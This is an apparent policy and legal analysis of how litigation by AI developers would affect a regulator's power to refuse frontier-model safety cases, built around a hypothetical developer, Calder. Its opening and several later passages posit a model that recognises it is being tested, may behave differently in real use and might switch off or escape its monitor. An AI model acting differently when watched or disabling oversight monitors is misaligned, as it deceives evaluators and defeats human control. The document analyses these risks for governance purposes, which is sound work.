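The regulator's staff object that, in many of the tasks, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, so it may behave differently in real use. The regulator finds that the safety case does not rule out dangerous behaviour and proposes to refuse approval. Calder answers with declarations from five experts.

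- A statistician calculates that, after 3,000 tasks without a failure, the true failure rate is below one in a thousand with 95% confidence.
- A researcher who studies the inner workings of models reports an experiment in which she suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test. It still left the monitor alone.
- A security engineer explains that a second monitor, which the model cannot reach, would stop it within a minute.
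- A risk analyst argues that the model is safer than human contractors with the same access.
- A famous professor writes that the model is safe and gives no reasons.

If the law requires only that a model pose an "acceptable risk", the regulator has to address these declarations on their merits. It can dismiss the professor's in a sentence. The statistician's figure is correct, since a model that failed once in a thousand tasks would have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day at that rate. The calculation also assumes that real tasks are like the simulated ones, which the staff doubt. And the human contractors don't all make the same mistake at once, as copies of one model might.

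The researcher's experiment is harder to answer because it addresses the staff's objection. The staff might reply that she could suppress only the signs she knew how to find. A court would probably defer to them if they explained this and pointed to similar experiments that missed something, but it would probably send the refusal back to the regulator if they merely called her findings speculative.

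The security engineer raises a different problem. Instead of refusing the model, the regulator could approve it on condition that customers use the second monitor. In *State Farm* the highway agency lost because it had ignored an obvious alternative, so the regulator should explain why this condition would not be enough, perhaps because the model could do serious damage in less than a minute.

If the AI law copied the drug statute's hearing procedure, the regulator would also have to decide whether to hold a hearing. Under the *Vanda* ruling, a regulator applying a general standard could refuse without a hearing only if Calder's evidence was conclusively deficient. At least two of the five declarations give specific reasons backed by evidence, so Calder would probably get a hearing, though it could still lose there.

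Now suppose a regulation names a particular test and requires a failure rate below one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A model would need to complete about 30,000 tasks without a failure. Calder's model completed only 3,000, so the application falls short whatever the experts say, and the regulator could explain its refusal in a paragraph. Calder could still argue that the threshold, which the regulator set after public comment, is arbitrary.

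A serious drawback of the precise standard is that Calder could pass by running another 27,000 simulated tasks, perhaps within days. If passing entitles Calder to approval, the regulator must approve the model, even though more of the same tests do nothing to address the staff's worry that the model recognizes them. Changing the test would take another round of public comment, and by then the next model might have learned to recognize the new test too.

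A regulator could use the precise test as a minimum and keep "acceptable risk" as a further requirement. It could then refuse weak applications quickly, and would face the harder argument with the experts only over models that passed the test but still worried its staff. It would have to publish the threshold in a regulation. The FDA lost in the Fifth Circuit because the judges decided it had applied an unwritten standard.

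Calder would be in a better position if its model were already on sale in Europe and the Commission wanted it withdrawn. Saying that a safety case "does not exclude" dangerous behaviour points to a gap in Calder's evidence, but EU judges would expect the Commission to have evidence of its own. The Secretary of Commerce would face the same difficulty at a hearing under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The Commission and the Secretary would both have a much stronger case if the model had switched off its monitor in even three of the 3,000 tasks.

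## Would AI developers' capacity to sue deter a regulator from rejecting their safety cases?

Calder could hire another five experts next week, and the regulator's staff would have to answer them too. That prospect would probably deter some refusals, mostly of borderline models, for which the staff can ask for more tests instead. But developers are unlikely to intimidate a regulator through wealth alone. It matters more whether the law makes them prove their models safe and how soon they will need the regulator's approval again.

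### Money and staff

The closest thing the United States has to a frontier AI regulator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small office in the Commerce Department. It tests models but cannot refuse them. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law.

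OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. That is 2,000 times what the centre receives. Pfizer takes in a little over $60 billion a year, while the FDA spends about $7 billion, roughly a third of it on drugs. Pfizer's revenue is therefore less than 30 times even the FDA's spending on drugs. Because the FDA can afford a long lawsuit, rich drug companies' restraint in suing it is weaker evidence about AI developers than it first appears.

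The gap in staff is also large. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute had just over 100 technical staff and the EU's AI Office had about 125 people in all. OpenAI alone employs several thousand.

Money would matter less in court, because the Justice Department usually defends federal agencies and the centre would not have to match a developer's legal bills. But the centre would have to supply the people who know why the model failed. $10 million pays for 40 people at $250,000 each, so a lawsuit that kept six of them busy for a year would take up 15% of the centre's staff. Even the FDA, which has thousands of people working on drugs, blamed Vanda's lawsuits for slowing it down.

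The Justice Department's help also depends on politics. It sided with xAI against Colorado, and the government dropped its appeal against MetLife after a change of president. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. A developer with allies in that office might not need to sue, much as Boeing got what it wanted from FAA managers and Congress.

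Expert evidence is also getting cheaper to produce. In Vanda's case, the court gave weight to experts who offered specific reasons and cited studies. A developer can have its own models search the literature, design experiments and draft a declaration for an engineer to check and sign. The regulator can use models too, but it might have to buy access to them from the same developer.

### Refusing without a settled test

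In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell see several ways in which drug-style approval would fit frontier models badly. The product is hard to define, and several companies may help build and deploy it. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the worst harms are, and a harm that starts in one place may spread. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation, and they think governments could learn how to overcome some of these problems from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

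Each difficulty gives Calder an argument. If it updates its model a month after applying, it can say the staff tested a version it no longer wants to sell. If the staff fear a harm that has never happened, Calder can call that fear speculative. If the danger arises only when a bank connects the model to its payment system, Calder can say the regulator should deal with the bank.

A careful refusal should survive all of these, because judges would probably defer to a forecast about a model's behaviour as they did to the NRC's forecast in *Baltimore Gas*. But a new regulator may not yet be able to tell applicants what it expects. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's proposal for federal oversight depends on, including institutions to assess the models, has not been built yet. The FDA successfully defended its vague guidance in the e-cigarette cases, but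 only after more than three years of litigation and a heavy defeat in the Fifth Circuit.

A regulator in this position could start with modest reasons for refusing. If Calder tested its model only on hour-long tasks but wants to sell it for week-long projects, the staff can refuse approval because of that difference, without having to explain how the model might cause a catastrophe.

### Evidence from the developer

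The regulator would get most of its information about a model from the company that built it. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would let outside evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only observer inside the company.

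But the FDA also relies on trials that companies run themselves, and it initially turned down half of the new kinds of drug in the study by Sacks and colleagues. It can do this because the company has to prove its case. If Calder's safety case leaves out the awkward experiments, the staff can refuse it as incomplete.

The government's dependence on the developer is a much bigger problem when the government has to prove danger, as it would after an emergency order against a model already on sale. Calder would hold most of the evidence against itself. Having people inside the company would help the regulator. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access", and says his company has begun working with some. They would be useful in a lawsuit only if the law let them tell the regulator and a judge what they had seen.

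### The first defeat

A new agency has no record of sound decisions to offset a bad one, and it lacks the reputation that, on Carpenter's account, has protected the FDA. The financial stability council was young when it lost to MetLife, and it was never again as willing to make designations. Every other developer would also learn from the first ruling on an AI law what "acceptable risk" means and how fully a regulator must explain a refusal.

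The agency has some control over this. It could first refuse a model whose developer had plainly not done the required tests, and so get a favourable precedent before any difficult refusal. But it can't choose when a dangerous model arrives. If the first bad safety case comes from the richest developer, six months after the agency opens, the staff will be tempted to approve the model with conditions.

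A regulator that loses in court can still refuse the same applicant again, as the NRC did with Honeywell. Congress could help by expecting some losses and not treating the first as proof that it had created the wrong agency.

### Would developers be back soon?

Large manufacturers seldom sue, partly because they will need the same regulator again. This reason should matter more to frontier developers, which release several models a year, than to drug companies, which may go years between applications.

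Suppose Calder applies to release four models a year, and each week of delay to a new model costs it $50 million. It sues over one refusal, and the case takes two years. If the dispute delays each of its next eight models by two weeks, because the regulator's staff are busy or annoyed, Calder loses $800 million. The refusal stays in force during the case, and by the time Calder wins, the model it sued over is eight releases out of date. A developer in this position would have reason to sue only to get a precedent or a very early ruling.

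But a precedent may be valuable to a company with eight more models to submit. Galanter's point about frequent litigants applies here, since a developer that expects repeated refusals can choose to fight the weakest one. The fear of annoying the regulator may also be exaggerated, as Vanda sued many times and still had three drugs approved.

Some developers also have less reason to care about goodwill. A company that publishes a model's weights needs only one approval, because it can't recall the copies. A start-up with a single model is more like Triton, the e-liquid maker, than like Boeing. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the largest developers as companies rather than model by model. That would make their relationship with the regulator permanent, which should discourage lawsuits over small matters. But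 a refusal that stopped a company from training any models would give it a strong reason to sue.

### Eighteen days in June

A dispute in 2026 offers some evidence. On 12 June the Trump administration, worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models, used export controls to bar the company from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5. In practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI. The company blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that the government had given no public explanation. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

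Anthropic worked with the Commerce Department to get its models back, and does not appear to have sued over the restrictions. It was willing to litigate, since it was already fighting the Pentagon in court. But the Pentagon had cut the company off, so Anthropic had little goodwill left to lose there, whereas the Commerce Department could restore its main products within weeks. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT ended in much the same way.

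So far this supports the view that developers would rather negotiate than sue. It also shows a government acting against one of the richest AI companies without a settled test or a published reason. The administration may simply not have feared a lawsuit, but it also had less to fear than most regulators, because the 2018 export-control statute exempts its decisions from APA review. Anthropic would have had to argue that the order was unconstitutional or clearly outside the statute. The episode fits the idea that governments act more boldly when companies can't easily sue, though the same administration excluded Claude from military work under laws that did allow a challenge.

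Acting boldly had drawbacks. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who both work on technology policy at free-market think tanks, warned that arbitrary, unexplained orders would make companies "slow-walk new models", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. Mowshowitz, who wants governments to be able to block models quickly, thought the order had permanently damaged relations with American allies.

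### Developers who ask for a veto

Some developers say they want a regulator that can refuse them. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei's principles include a power to block both commercial releases and internal training that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public", under what he calls "a well-defined administrative process".

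Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, came between the two. It would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how much the order would hurt the developer.

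Under the draft, the government would have to go to court every time it wanted to block an AI system, whereas under a drug-style law the refused company decides whether to sue, and most don't. In the threshold model used earlier, if a court case is certain and the agency's chance of losing rises from 30% to 60%, the agency would block a system only if it saw more than a 48% chance that the system was unsafe, instead of 32.8%. The numbers are invented, but the threshold would clearly rise. A developer can probably do more to prevent refusals by influencing how the law is written than by threatening to sue under it.

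Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the approach but accepted that the draft needed changes. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino said that the law already deals with urgent workplace dangers in a similar way. He said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said it was probably time to revisit the draft's damage threshold, which came from California law.

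Mowshowitz replied that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should block a model first and argue about it afterwards. He wants a formal power to do this that companies can quickly challenge in court. His argument is persuasive for a model that might escape its developer's control, because waiting a month for a judge could be too long. Anthropic's worry about abuse also has some basis, since the government had acted against it twice that year, once without explaining why.

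Amodei's public support for a veto should still make a difference, because Anthropic would look foolish if it told a court that no government should have that power. But it could argue that its own model did not pose an unacceptable risk, or that the process was not well defined. OpenAI's proposal would not let the evaluator block a release, and xAI has sued three states over much milder laws. A regulator has to prepare for the developer most likely to sue. Amodei similarly warns that, under self-regulation, one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public.

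### Do safety cases suit American law?

After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, an inquiry found that government inspectors had visited weeks earlier and missed obvious faults. Britain then made safety cases central to offshore oil regulation, requiring each operator to make a detailed argument that its own installation was safe. Hopkins recounts in *Explaining “Safety Case”* that a presidential commission recommended something similar for the United States after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

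The law professor Rena Steinzor thought this a mistake. In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), she objected that British safety cases were confidential. Only the company, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative could read one in full, which she considered contrary to American law. She also objected to the risks that Britain tolerated, including a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a given worker dying. The second criticism is a little unfair, because operators also had to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, so one in 1,000 was more of an upper limit than a target.

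Her point about staff is harder to answer. The American offshore agency had 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations in the Gulf of Mexico. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) reported one inspector for every 56 installations in the United States and about one for every three in Britain, where regulators questioned companies closely about the assumptions behind their disaster scenarios. Steinzor thought even a minimally effective American system would need far more inspectors than Congress was likely to pay for. She also pointed out that BP, which operated the well that blew out in the Gulf, had worked under the British system for years.

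Steinzor's objections bear on lawsuits over refusals, though such lawsuits were not her subject. Each safety case is tailor-made, so the regulator has to judge it under a general standard, and after *Vanda* refusals under a general standard are the hardest to issue without a hearing. Secrecy worsens the imbalance between the two sides. Calder knows exactly what the regulator got wrong in refusing its model, while the people a bad approval would endanger have never seen the safety case. A regulator with too few staff also can't question a company closely enough to write a convincing refusal.

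Her own solution was to require the best available fail-safe equipment, open the documents to outsiders and rely on strong civil and criminal liability. For AI, the first might mean requiring every developer to install a second monitor that its model cannot reach. A regulator could then refuse a model that lacked one without having to win an argument about the model's intentions. But nobody knows which safeguards should be compulsory for models more capable than today's, which is the main argument for letting developers make their own case.

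### What better-protected refusals would cost

Congress could make sound refusals easier to defend in several ways. We can see the drawbacks of each by assuming that Calder's model is safe and the staff have misjudged it.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer would probably help the regulator most, because its staff could then refuse the model over a gap in the evidence. But Calder may never be able to fill that gap. No number of simulated tasks can prove that a model behaves the same way when it detects that a task is real, so a safe model might stay off the market for years. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to state what evidence would lead it to approve the model. With that statement on record, the regulator would find it hard to demand something else later.

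Precise published criteria would shorten the argument, since a model that failed a test would be rejected whatever Calder's experts said. But a safe model can fail a badly designed test, so the regulator might allow exemptions, and companies would sue over refused exemptions instead, as Honeywell did. By contrast, according to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set a standard for what counts as a safe model.

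A complete written record does little harm to a wrongly refused company and may help it. If the regulator's staff have to write down each objection, Calder's answer and why the answer failed, they may notice their mistake. They should also state which objections would justify a refusal on their own. Calder has to wait while they write the record, which may also contain its security arrangements, so the court would need to keep parts of it secret.

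A rule that a lawsuit never automatically suspends a refusal would change little for a new model, which could not go on sale anyway. It would matter more when the regulator orders a company to withdraw a model already in use. If Calder challenged such an order and won after two years, it would not recover its lost sales or the customers who had moved to a rival. Congress could compensate companies that win, but that would give the regulator a new reason to avoid refusing anyone.

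A specialist tribunal with a deadline would be the most valuable reform for Calder. With a 60-day limit, like the one for emergency appeals by pilots, Calder would get a decision while the model was still worth selling. The tribunal could also save the staff a year or more of litigation. But if it could replace the regulator's judgment with its own, the regulator would lose the deference that protects it in court and might lose more often. Congress would struggle to find members who understood frontier models and had no stake in a developer, and sixty days might be too short for Calder to run new experiments. Even so, a tribunal looks better than asking a judge with no technical staff to decide every question without deference to anyone.

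A protected litigation budget, funded by fees, would stop one lawsuit from using up the money for testing. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data. Twenty model applications a year at that price would raise over $80 million, about as much as Britain's institute gets. The regulator should spend most of this on engineers who can write and defend a refusal, because the Justice Department already has lawyers. But Calder would be paying for its opponents, and a regulator that didn't feel the cost of a lawsuit might defend a bad refusal for longer. A flat fee would also be hard on small companies. Anthropic's June framework would avoid this by covering only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending.

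The last option is to let outsiders challenge approvals, so that the regulator could face a challenge for approving a safety case as well as for rejecting one. Congress can't give everyone the right to sue, because federal courts require a concrete injury, which the doctors who challenged mifepristone couldn't show. But it could let outsiders demand a hearing inside the agency, as people near a proposed reactor can. At Byron, local groups used such hearings to make Commonwealth Edison defend its inspectors. They could do so because they had access to the evidence, so AI hearings would need at least a detailed public summary of the safety case. The July version of the FRONTIER Act offered a weaker check, a yearly GAO report on whether AI auditors remain independent of developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

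Even if the regulator admitted its mistake and approved Calder's model, a rival or a campaign group could challenge the approval in court. A regulator that expected to be sued whatever it decided might also delay its decision by asking for another round of tests, which would keep Calder's safe model off the market without giving Calder a refusal to appeal.
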